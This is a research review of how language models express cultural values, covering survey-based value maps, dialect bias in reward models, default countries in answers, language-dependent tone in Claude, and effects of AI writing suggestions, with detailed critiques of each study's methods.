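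This study is the source for the claim that reward models disfavour African American English, and its evidence is mixed. All 17 models scored the standard English answers higher than the versions converted to African American English, with *d* between 0.44 and 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The converted text may have scored lower because it read oddly. Speakers of the dialect had rated earlier output from part of the conversion program only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs are also limited as evidence, because most were tweets that didn't answer a prompt. When the prompt was in dialect, the models also scored standard English replies above dialect replies, but Mire and colleagues tested this only with converted text.

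Some users may prefer replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Other research, cited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, found that Black users want to choose when a model uses the dialect. Users lose that choice when a model standardises their drafts without being asked.

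## Survey tests of the values language models express

To find out whose values a language model expresses, researchers usually give it questions and answer options from opinion surveys already conducted with national samples. They then measure which country's answers are closest to the model's answers. This method suits the claim that models encode dominant worldviews, because the surveys record each population's views independently of any model.

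*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reviews three studies from 2023. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al.) found that models' answers disproportionately matched the views of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al.) compared models' answers with those of people in many countries and found gaps that remained even when the prompt named the country to represent. *Which Humans?* (Atari et al.) found that models answered most like people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The models in all three studies are now obsolete, but later researchers have kept the method.

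### The cultural map

The best-known version of the test uses a map of the world's values by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map is based on people's answers to ten questions: how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is, how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are, how proud they are of their nationality, whether more respect for authority would be good, what their country should aim for, and what children should learn at home.

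Principal component analysis reduces the ten answers to two numbers. It first converts each answer into the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the average, so that a ten-point scale doesn't outweigh a three-point one. It then finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most from person to person, and a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The researchers then rotate the axes defined by these two sums so that each depends mainly on a few questions.

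One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. Questions about happiness, trust, petitions, homosexuality and national aims mainly determine this axis. The other axis runs from traditional to secular values. *Inglehart's values* lists the questions behind it, which cover God, abortion, national pride, authority and the upbringing of children.

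Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses and placed 107 countries and territories on it. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions with the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." For every model except GPT-3, they repeated this with nine similar wordings of the instruction and averaged the positions.

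All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. Its average distance across countries was 2.42. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied more on the secular axis and showed no trend over time.

Tao and colleagues list the three countries nearest to each of the four newer models, and the United States is never among them. The result is therefore better evidence that the models lean towards the values of rich, liberal countries than that they lean towards American values in particular. Closeness on the map is also a rough measure of similarity, since the two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers.

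The wording of the prompt matters too. When asked to answer as an average human being, GPT-4o gave answers resembling those of Finns. That is a poor description of humanity, but it doesn't establish which values the model expresses when it isn't asked to play a role. Tao and colleagues also warn that survey answers may not predict what a model does in ordinary conversation.

Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told five more recent American models to answer as people in 234 occupations. For most groups of occupations, the answers stayed on the self-expression side of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, many of them near Protestant Europe. Answers given as accountants and cybersecurity staff moved towards the secular values typical of the map's Confucian region, while those given as religious workers moved towards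 traditional values.

### Twelve models on the same map

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with twelve models, five of them developed wholly or partly in China. They asked every question in English, using the ten wordings in neutral, friendly and combative tones. The table gives each model's position under the neutral tone, with higher numbers meaning more self-expressive and more secular. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model failed their test for noise, explained below.

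| Model | Origin | Self-expression | Secular | Too noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 | 10% |
| Gemma2-2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 | 50% |
| Phi3-Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 | 50% |
| Llama3.1-8B | US | none | none | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 70% |
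| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 20% |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 90% |
| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | none | none | 44% |

All ten models with a position on the map are in its self-expressive half. If each model were equally likely to land in either half by chance, the probability of all ten landing in the same half would be 1 in 512. The models are not independent, since they share methods and probably much of their training text, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the agreement.

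The models split on the other axis, with six on the secular side and four on the traditional side. The average of the ten positions is close to the one Nguyen and Ahmad take from Tao and colleagues, but the individual positions vary widely. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which come from the same company, are about 3 units apart. Half the map is also a much larger area than the corner occupied by Protestant Europe. It includes Uruguay, for instance, so a position in that half doesn't make a model Western.

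Two models could not be placed on the map because a position requires answers to all ten questions. Llama3.1-8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, gave no usable answer about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the questions that best separate cultures are also those that safety training teaches models to avoid. The test may therefore become harder to run as developers make models more cautious.

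Mistral-7B shifted by 2.41 units when only the tone of the prompt changed from neutral, a shift Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between countries. Qwen2.5-3B shifted by at most 0.11. A shift of 2.41 makes Mistral's nearest country meaningless, but even if all of it had been towards survival values, Mistral would have stayed in the self-expressive half. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed models further towards self-expression.

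### What the noise ratio measures

To judge whether an answer says anything stable about a model, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much a model's answer varies over ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds, the second how much it varies across the 30 prompts, and the third how much the models' average answers differ from one another. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own variation is larger than the typical difference between models.

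When Gemma2-2B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, its answers varied by 1.62 between seeds and 1.52 between prompts. The spread between models on that question was 1.90. The ratio of Gemma2-2B's combined variation to the spread between models is (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90, or 1.65, so the answer fails.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 cases where Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate it. The highest was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. Newer or larger models were not always steadier, since GPT-4o failed on six questions and GPT-4o-mini on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on one, but the researchers ran it at a fixed setting that allowed no variation between seeds, so its true ratios may be higher.

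Adding the two kinds of noise is deliberately strict. If they are independent, they are usually combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Under that method, Gemma would still fail on God, with a ratio of 1.17, but GPT-4o-mini's ratio for national pride would drop from 1.18 to 0.86. The count of 49 therefore depends partly on the formula.

The larger problem is that the ratio's denominator, σ_culture, measures only the spread between models. Nguyen and Ahmad call it the cultural signal, but it includes no human answers. Suppose twelve models' average answers about abortion all lie between 8 and 9, with a spread of 0.4, and each model's noise adds up to 0.8. The ratio is 2, so the models clearly fail. If people in some country average 3, every model is still at least 5 points more permissive than they are. The ratio shows that these models can't be told apart on abortion,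 but it can't show whether their shared lean is real. The more alike the models are, the smaller σ_culture becomes and the more easily they fail.

Passing doesn't prove much either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on homosexuality, with a ratio of 0.57, although 25 of 29 alternative prompts produced a different number from the first prompt. The measure counts any change, so a move from 8 to 7 counts the same as a move from 8 to 2. Qwen2.5-3B passed on all ten questions, but its position was above the plotted area of the map.

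Nguyen and Ahmad state that their ratio tests reliability, meaning whether repeated measurements agree. Reliability does not establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives consistent readings that do not track the temperature.

### Answer order and neutral options

Small changes in format also affect the large commercial models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. This comparison slightly overstates the models' inconsistency,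 because a country's figure averages many people's answers and so varies smoothly, while a single answer on a four-point scale can only change in steps of a third of the range.

Option order could affect where models fall on the cultural map, because neither Tao and colleagues nor Nguyen and Ahmad reversed the options. "Very happy", "most people can be trusted" and "have signed a petition" all come first in their lists, and all three count towards self-expression. A tendency to pick the first option would therefore move many models towards self-expression. Option order can't fully explain the results, though, because the tolerant end of the homosexuality scale comes last, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B chose the maximum of 10 whenever they answered.

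Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, the reverse of what a simple pro-Western bias would produce. Khan and colleagues later used a four-point scale with no midpoint, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time, for all pairs of 11 countries. Wang and Suresh's chatbots behaved similarly with public rules, leaning fully towards the United States only when an instruction demanded a single answer. A forced choice can reveal a slight tilt, but it is weak evidence of how often that tilt would appear if the model were free not to choose.

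Khan and colleagues also warn against generalising from a few topics. They grouped countries by one or two dimensions of culture and compared the result with a grouping based on six. The groupings matched at close to chance level, whether the answers came from people or models. They cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that two generally liberal OpenAI models gave notably conservative answers about religion.

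Random instability makes each model's position less certain but doesn't push all the models in one direction, so these findings don't show that the shared lean is caused by question format. They do undermine claims that a particular model's values resemble those of Finns or Australians.

### Scoring advice instead of answers

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models by asking for advice instead of using a questionnaire. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts covered 10 countries. For the United States, the prompt was in English and named no country. For each of the other nine, one version used the local language, a second added a sentence such as "I am from India", and a third stated the country in English.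 The study collected 840 replies.

The headline figure is a gap between the advice and local values:

gap = advice score − survey score

The scores for the advice and for the people it was meant for both run from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the advice scored 0.76 points higher, so it seemed more individualist than the people. The gap was larger for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) than for Gemini (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and Japan had the only negative one, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata takes the Japanese result as a sign that models rely on an outdated stereotype of a group-minded Japan.

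Two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored the advice, and the audit used the average of their scores. Their scores correlated at 0.575, so each judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The judges received the reply and the user's country but not the dilemma. The user's country, such as Japan, could have influenced the score, and no human rater checked for this.

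The survey scores have a more serious fault. Jeripity Venkata took them from five numbered questions in the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey, an academic survey of people in many countries. The labels in the audit don't match the World Values Survey questionnaire:

| Question | Label in the audit | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
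| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is |

Only the last label is right. The audit therefore seems to have subtracted people's confidence in universities from the advice on the dilemma about a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career. GPT-4o agreed reasonably well with the choice of label for each dilemma, but that check could not detect labels that belonged to other questions.

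The conversion to a five-point scale also looks wrong. On Q71, which covers confidence in the government, China scores exactly 1.00 and Mexico exactly 5.00. Under the audit's formula, these scores would be possible only if every Chinese respondent had a great deal of confidence and every Mexican respondent had none. The unweighted US counts published by the World Values Survey (2024) give a score of about 3.6, but the audit reports 4.10. The conversion appears to have exaggerated the differences between countries.

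These errors affect the most striking results. Advice for Japan averaged about 3.7, much the same as for Mexico and China. Japan's gap is negative because its survey score is the highest of the ten, partly because it scored a perfect five on both the low importance of religion and what the audit calls divorce. The negative gap is therefore poor evidence of a stereotype. For Nigeria, a third of the replies came from English prompts that did not mention the country, which gave the models no cue to adapt their advice.

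The audit's numbers imply a gap of about +0.65 for the United States, compared with an average of about +0.77 for the other nine countries. If the models simply expressed American values, the American gap should be near zero. Most of the reported gap may come from subtracting two scales that don't share a midpoint.

The advice scores can still be interpreted without the survey. Replies to the American prompt averaged 4.23, and replies to prompts that named another country averaged about 3.7. Indian users got the least individualist advice, at 3.04, almost the midpoint of the scale. If the two other models that scored the advice did so accurately, the models tended to favour personal choice, but less so when the prompt named another country. It is still unknown whether they adapted too little or too much for people in those countries.

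### Chinese-built models and the training text

Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean they found could come from the English prompts, the make-up of the training text, or the values of an American development team. Models built in China offer a partial test of the last explanation, because their developers are not American.

Most of the evidence suggests that Chinese models also lean toward Western values. The four wholly Chinese models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study all fell in the self-expressive half. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that US values persist in Chinese models. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, which scores countries on dimensions such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 closely matched American answers. Their answers were not close to Chinese ones, even when they were prompted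 in Chinese or told to answer as someone from China.

However, the results are too mixed to support a firm statement about the values of "Chinese models." *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen's positions matched Chinese values on all of Hofstede's dimensions, while DeepSeek resembled the American models on some of them. The study still concludes that the two Chinese models together closely reflect Chinese values. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, GPT-4, an American model, came out closer to China when prompted in English.

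When Chinese models show the lean, that is evidence against the developers' nationality being its main cause. It is much weaker evidence against the training text being the cause, because a company in China can train on many of the same English web pages as a company in California. Nguyen and Ahmad nevertheless conclude that the lean reflects the survey, as researchers have given it to models, more than the training text. They rely partly on AceGPT-7B, whose extra training in Arabic did not bring it near any Arab country. But that model had no valid position. It landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe only when the researchers filled in its missing answer with the middle of the scale, and they rightly treat this result as just an illustration.

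English prompts can't fully explain this either. Prompting in Chinese moved GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 towards Chinese answers but did not do the same for DeepSeek or GPT-5.

Post-training is a more promising explanation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten basic values, including achievement, tradition and security. Most models, including Chinese ones, differed more from their closest country than any two countries differed from each other, so even the closest country may not be a good match for a model's values. The researchers suspect that training text and human feedback together amplify whatever people describe most positively. An assistant trained to be cheerful, trusting and tolerant would score on the self-expressive side of the cultural map even if nobody had intended to make it Western.

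Zhang and colleagues compared models' answers before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The answers always changed, but in different directions. Qwen's moved towards the human average, while those of early Llama models moved in a very different direction. If post-training had a common effect, the changes should have been more uniform.

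## What models fill in when a question names no place or culture

Most people ask chatbots open questions, without the list of answers a survey provides, and often don't say which country they mean. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) studied which countries language models fill in.

### Which country a model picks

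The researchers prepared 1,320 questions in English, 20 on each of 66 subjects, and translated them into 23 other languages. Two examples are "What is the role of neighbors?" and "What traditional dances exist?" Each question had a placeholder instead of a country, and the researchers instructed the models to be brief and choose the place themselves. Eight models answered, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o-mini then listed up to five countries that each answer referred to. The researchers checked 264 of these lists by hand, in four languages, and found 98% correct.

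The models mostly referred to countries where the language of the prompt is official. These references made up between 43% (Command-R) and 78% (GPT-4o-mini) of the total. The share was generally higher for languages with little text online, reaching 83% for Assamese compared with 31% for English.

Among the remaining references, Japan led in five models and the United States in two, and they tied in Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,493 each. Across all eight models, Japan had 13,261 references and the United States 9,518. These totals overstate Japan's lead because they exclude references to the United States in answers to English questions but include references to Japan in those answers. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, each country led in 11, and Japan had 10,368 references in total and the United States 8,782.

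Even so, when asked in English, the models named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times, which a simple "Western default" can't explain. On public rules, the chatbots in Wang and Suresh's study mostly chose the United States when they had to give one answer in English, so the default country seems to depend on the subject. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' own results also vary by subject. The United States was ahead of Japan on geography and the economy, Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history, and Greece stood out on beliefs.

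The results fit better with a default towards rich and internationally famous countries. For example, Japan appeared 843 times in the models' answers to Spanish questions, while India, which has more than ten times as many people, appeared 130 times.

But a model can pick Japan as an example without answering from a Japanese point of view. A model told to choose a place may choose one that foreigners often write about, and its description of Japanese manners may come from guidebooks for tourists. The study counted countries and did not examine how the answers described them. It is evidence against the claim that models always choose Western settings, but it does not show whether they describe other settings as a Western visitor would.

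### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers also compared the pretrained ("base") and finished versions of eight open models, using only the English questions. They measured how evenly each model spread its references with normalised entropy:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of references that went to country *i*, and *n* is the number of countries the model mentioned. If a model mentions four countries equally often, *H* is 1. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the top of the fraction is 0.94 and the bottom is 1.39, so *H* is 0.68. A lower value means the references are more concentrated in a few countries.

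On average, entropy fell from 0.73 in the base models to 0.65 in the finished ones. The paper states that entropy fell for all models, but its figures show a rise for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.70 to 0.71.

A longer list of countries can also lower the measure. Suppose a model that mentioned four countries equally often now gives each of them 24% of its mentions and gives four new countries 1% each. *H* falls from 1 to 0.75, even though the model mentions more countries. The finished models mentioned 149 countries on average, against 116. Multiplying each model's entropy by log *n*, where *n* is the number of countries the paper reports for it, removes this effect. The result still falls for six of the eight models but rises for both Gemma models. Most of the evidence for greater concentration therefore holds, though it is weaker than the paper suggests.

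Missing answers also complicate the counts. On average, the base models gave no usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the finished models. Per 100 answered questions, references to Japan rose from about 14 in the base models to 26 in the finished ones, while references to the United States went from 28 to 26. Fine-tuning made Japan more prominent in all eight models but did not consistently do so for the United States. In the three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, references to the United States fell and references to China rose from 134 to 642.

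To find out which post-training stage caused the difference, the researchers tested the OLMo models, because their developers publish intermediate versions. Each cell below gives references to Japan, references to the United States, and normalised entropy.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 64 / 97 / 0.84 | 130 / 520 / 0.63 | 163 / 566 / 0.64 |
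| OLMo-2-32B | 61 / 216 / 0.77 | 361 / 390 / 0.65 | 221 / 368 / 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 35 / 186 / 0.74 | 395 / 212 / 0.66 | 478 / 171 / 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 35 / 186 / 0.74 | 453 / 213 / 0.66 | 386 / 289 / 0.68 |

The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning. The smaller OLMo 2 model moved mainly towards the United States and the OLMo 3 models towards Japan. The choice of example answers may therefore matter a great deal, but the researchers did not search the examples for either country.

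The base and finished models differed in their prompts as well as their training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them four worked examples, two of which began "I'll choose" and named a country. They treated answers that merely repeated one of those countries as missing. When they gave three finished OLMo models the same examples, the lean towards Japan and the United States largely remained. The prompt is unlikely to explain the whole change, but nobody has repeated the comparison in other languages.

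### Holidays and travel advice

An earlier study, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), found that three OpenAI models, now obsolete, often drew on the culture of English-speaking countries when answering in other languages. The researchers asked in 11 languages for lists of ten holidays, songs, books, mountains and other things, without naming a country. When asked in Chinese for public holidays, ChatGPT included St Patrick's Day, Halloween, Thanksgiving and the Fourth of July.

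Wang and colleagues scored each list by how many of its ten items belonged to a culture associated with the language of the question. ChatGPT averaged 7.3 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. A list of public holidays from around the world would be a fair answer to a question that names no country, but it would score low in English too. Models could avoid defaulting to a foreign culture even then, since ERNIE, which was trained on both Chinese and English text, scored 7.6 in Chinese, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.

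By contrast, in the 2026 study, 48% of the references in Chinese answers were to places where Chinese is an official language. This may be progress, but telling a model to choose one place is a different task from asking it for a list of ten things.

*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) examines what such answers leave out. It distinguishes omission, when a model never mentions a place, from simplification, when the model mentions the place but shows only one side of it.

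To measure omission, they collected 280 replies to prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?", covering seven interests. The replies never named a city in 8 of the world's 22 sub-regions, including West, East and Central Africa, Central Asia and the Caribbean. Southern European cities appeared in 49% of replies, and Western European and East Asian cities each appeared in 41%. South Asia came up mainly when the user mentioned spirituality.

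The researchers did not compare these shares with where people travel or what they enjoy. Paris is a sensible answer for someone who likes art, but a model that always gives the most obvious answer will leave out most of the world, including most of Europe. London was the only Northern European city in the replies, and Paris made up 94% of the references to Western Europe. Omission also hurts little-known cities in rich countries, although a city like Oslo has other ways to attract visitors.

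In the test for simplification, a pretrained model wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and crowd workers noted the themes in each. Nine of the ten cities with the least about culture were in Africa or Asia, as were seven of the ten with the most about the economy. These counts depend on how many of the 50 cities were in those regions, so the rates are more informative. About 21% of the descriptions of African cities mentioned culture, significantly fewer than for Europe or either part of the Americas, and 20% mentioned the economy, more than for any other continent. The continents did differ, but the descriptions did not reduce Africa to its economy, since they mentioned its culture about as often.

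Some one-sided descriptions are accurate. One text about Mogadishu discussed only Somalia's civil war. Leaving the war out would have been misleading, but the text should have covered other aspects of the city too.

Models can also merge cultures even when the question names a country. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, looked for this inside three open models. They took the internal values a model computed while answering a question about one country, inserted them into a second prompt, and had the model list what it associated with them. They measured how much of one culture's distinctive knowledge also appeared in the lists for other cultures. The models tended to merge distinct cultures into dominant ones. The effect was weaker for cultures with little text online, probably because the models knew too little about them to merge much.

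According to the University of Kentucky, researchers who studied ChatGPT's answers about places regard such biases as structural features that cannot simply be corrected. They trace the biases to centuries of uneven information, with some places much better documented in English than others. That may explain why models have more information about Paris than about Lagos, but it explains less well why the same OLMo model named Japan 35 times before fine-tuning and 395 times after it.

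### How Claude's answers differ by language

A default can also be a way of answering. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and the 20 languages most common on Claude.ai. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, Claude expressed in each conversation. The researchers then reduced these marks to four scales, based on which values tended to appear together.

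Claude's responses varied most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often affirmed people's ideas and joked with them. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of its quality.

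However, users of different languages also ask for different things. If Hindi speakers wanted encouragement more often and Russian speakers wanted criticism, the averages would differ even if Claude treated identical requests identically. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, but this only removes differences that the labels capture, and two conversations about changing jobs can still contain very different requests. Giving Claude the same requests translated into all 20 languages would be a cleaner test.

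The labels are another weak point. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned them and that Anthropic could not fully rule out that a conversation's language affected them. For example, the model might label a polite formula that is routine in Arabic as warmth. The four scales also capture only about 15% of the variation in the values.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how much of the variation is desirable. If Claude is following each language's conventions, the differences may be what users want. If Hindi speakers get less candid criticism because Claude's training worked less well in Hindi, they get a worse service, which is a different harm from having an English speaker's outlook imposed on them.

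### Whether defaults change what people write

None of these studies measured an effect on users. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) comes slightly closer, reporting that evaluators felt uncomfortable when a chatbot assumed they were in the United States although the prompt mentioned no location. Discomfort is a reaction to an answer, though, and people who feel it may ignore what the chatbot suggests.

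For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha ran an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose which participants would see suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and did not tell the model where the writer lived.

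The researchers measured how similar two texts were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The highest possible score is 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the emails, which gave people little reason to mention Indian food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, although there were only 53 emails in one condition and 65 in the other.

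Participants were randomly assigned to see suggestions or not, so the experiment is good evidence that the suggestions changed the texts. Corrected grammar does not explain the change, since errors in the Indian texts did not fall significantly. However, the statistical tests overstate the significance of the results, because the researchers treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations even though the same few hundred texts appear in many pairs.

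It is less clear that the suggestions made Indians write like Americans. They moved Indian texts towards unaided American ones (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved American texts towards unaided Indian ones (*d* = 0.12). But Indians took 53% of their text from the model, compared with 42% for Americans, and heavier use alone could produce a bigger shift. Texts within each group also became more similar to each other, so part of the effect was a general move towards GPT-4o's style.

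The suggestions were often poor guesses for Indian writers. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. No Indian chose sushi without suggestions, but three texts written with suggestions featured it. The share who wrote about Christmas barely changed, from 3 of 24 without suggestions to 5 of 36 with them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small to show a change in preferences.

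They count sushi as a sign of Western bias although it is Japanese, which is reasonable because sushi is a common favourite in American cities. Fernandez de Landa's study would have counted the same answer as a reference to Japan. Counting references to countries can therefore reveal little about whose outlook a default reflects.

The wording changed even when the subject stayed Indian. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family and lighting earthen lamps. Another text, written with suggestions, also mentioned lamps but added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", a phrase that would suit almost any festival. The researchers selected these examples, and nobody checked whether the writers minded the result or kept writing that way afterwards.

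### Traditional and religious knowledge beside science

Critics also say that models treat scientific knowledge as the default and other knowledge as a curiosity. A model can treat a tradition unfairly by misreporting it or by holding its claims to a stricter standard than comparable ones, but it does neither when it rejects a traditional claim because good evidence contradicts it.

According to an article in The Point, ChatGPT was asked for a physics lesson that included Indigenous perspectives and suggested comparing them with "scientific explanations of flight". The comparison assumes that Indigenous people have no scientific knowledge of flight. But someone who can shape a boomerang to return knows something about flight that physics can explain and gives no reason to reject. No false claim was at issue, so the complaint about unequal respect seems justified, though it rests on a single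 example.

*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. It argues that requiring one indisputable answer to every question makes one theory of knowledge the standard for factuality. Its main example is dates, which make up 31.3% of the questions. It points out that many communities use other calendars or mark time by seasons and relationships. But a date in the Islamic calendar and its Western equivalent refer to the same day, so using one doesn't make the other false. The criticism is stronger when applied to the choice of subjects, since a test built from well-documented dates can't show whether a model knows things that people record in other ways.

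A clearer test measures whether models know what a tradition teaches, regardless of whether it is true. In *TreeProbe*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,719 questions about Tibetan medicine with the help of its practitioners. Each multiple-choice question had four options: the right answer according to the *Four Tantras*, the tradition's founding text; a wrong answer from Tibetan medicine; an answer from Chinese medicine; and an answer from biomedicine. The best of six models, Qwen3.5, averaged 61% without a worked example, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 41%.

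The researchers conclude that the models' mistakes drift towards other medical systems. They measure this by dividing the number of Chinese and biomedical errors by the number of Tibetan ones and taking the logarithm, and they treat anything above zero as drift. But two of the three wrong options come from outside Tibetan medicine, so a model that picked wrong options at random would score log 2, or 0.69. The models scored between about 0.48 and 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, 62% to 71% of their errors were Chinese or biomedical, compared with 67% by chance.

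A second test gives better evidence. The researchers took treatment questions that a model had already answered correctly, made clear in the prompt that they were about Tibetan medicine, and offered three options, each correct in one of the three systems. Four models chose the Tibetan answer 72% to 85% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 58% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 50%. Lack of knowledge may still explain part of these results, because the last two models also scored lowest on the original questions and had probably guessed more of their right answers.

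When models did answer from outside Tibetan medicine, three of them drew mainly on Chinese medicine, which again doesn't fit a simple Western default. A wrong answer here is an error about Tibetan medicine, whether or not the Tibetan treatment works. A patient who asks what will cure an illness is asking a different question, and recommending a proven drug in reply is not disrespectful.

Finding such mistakes takes people who know the tradition. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai‘i, cites evidence that audits often miss harms when the auditors lack the relevant experience or cultural knowledge.

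*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested models for a double standard by offering the same evidence for natural and spiritual explanations. In an invented village, one man had forecast the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. Each then backed an explanation of a local event, for example that goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground had caused a summer fever. In five of six models, the better forecaster's support raised the credibility of natural explanations by 18 to 30 points more than the other man's did, on a 100-point scale. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points.

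That is reasonable if spirits don't exist, since a good record of forecasting rivers shouldn't make anyone believe in them. Guan therefore told the models that they were lifelong villagers in a world where spirits do exist. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the better record still added 25 to 27 points to natural explanations and only 5 to 9 to spiritual ones. The gap disappeared for Qwen3.5-27B. The other three models may have treated river forecasts as irrelevant to spirits. Sonnet gave the record more weight when the forecaster said a river spirit had guided him, which suggests that relevance affected its answers. The test used only eight pairs of explanations, so it is at most weak evidence of a double standard.

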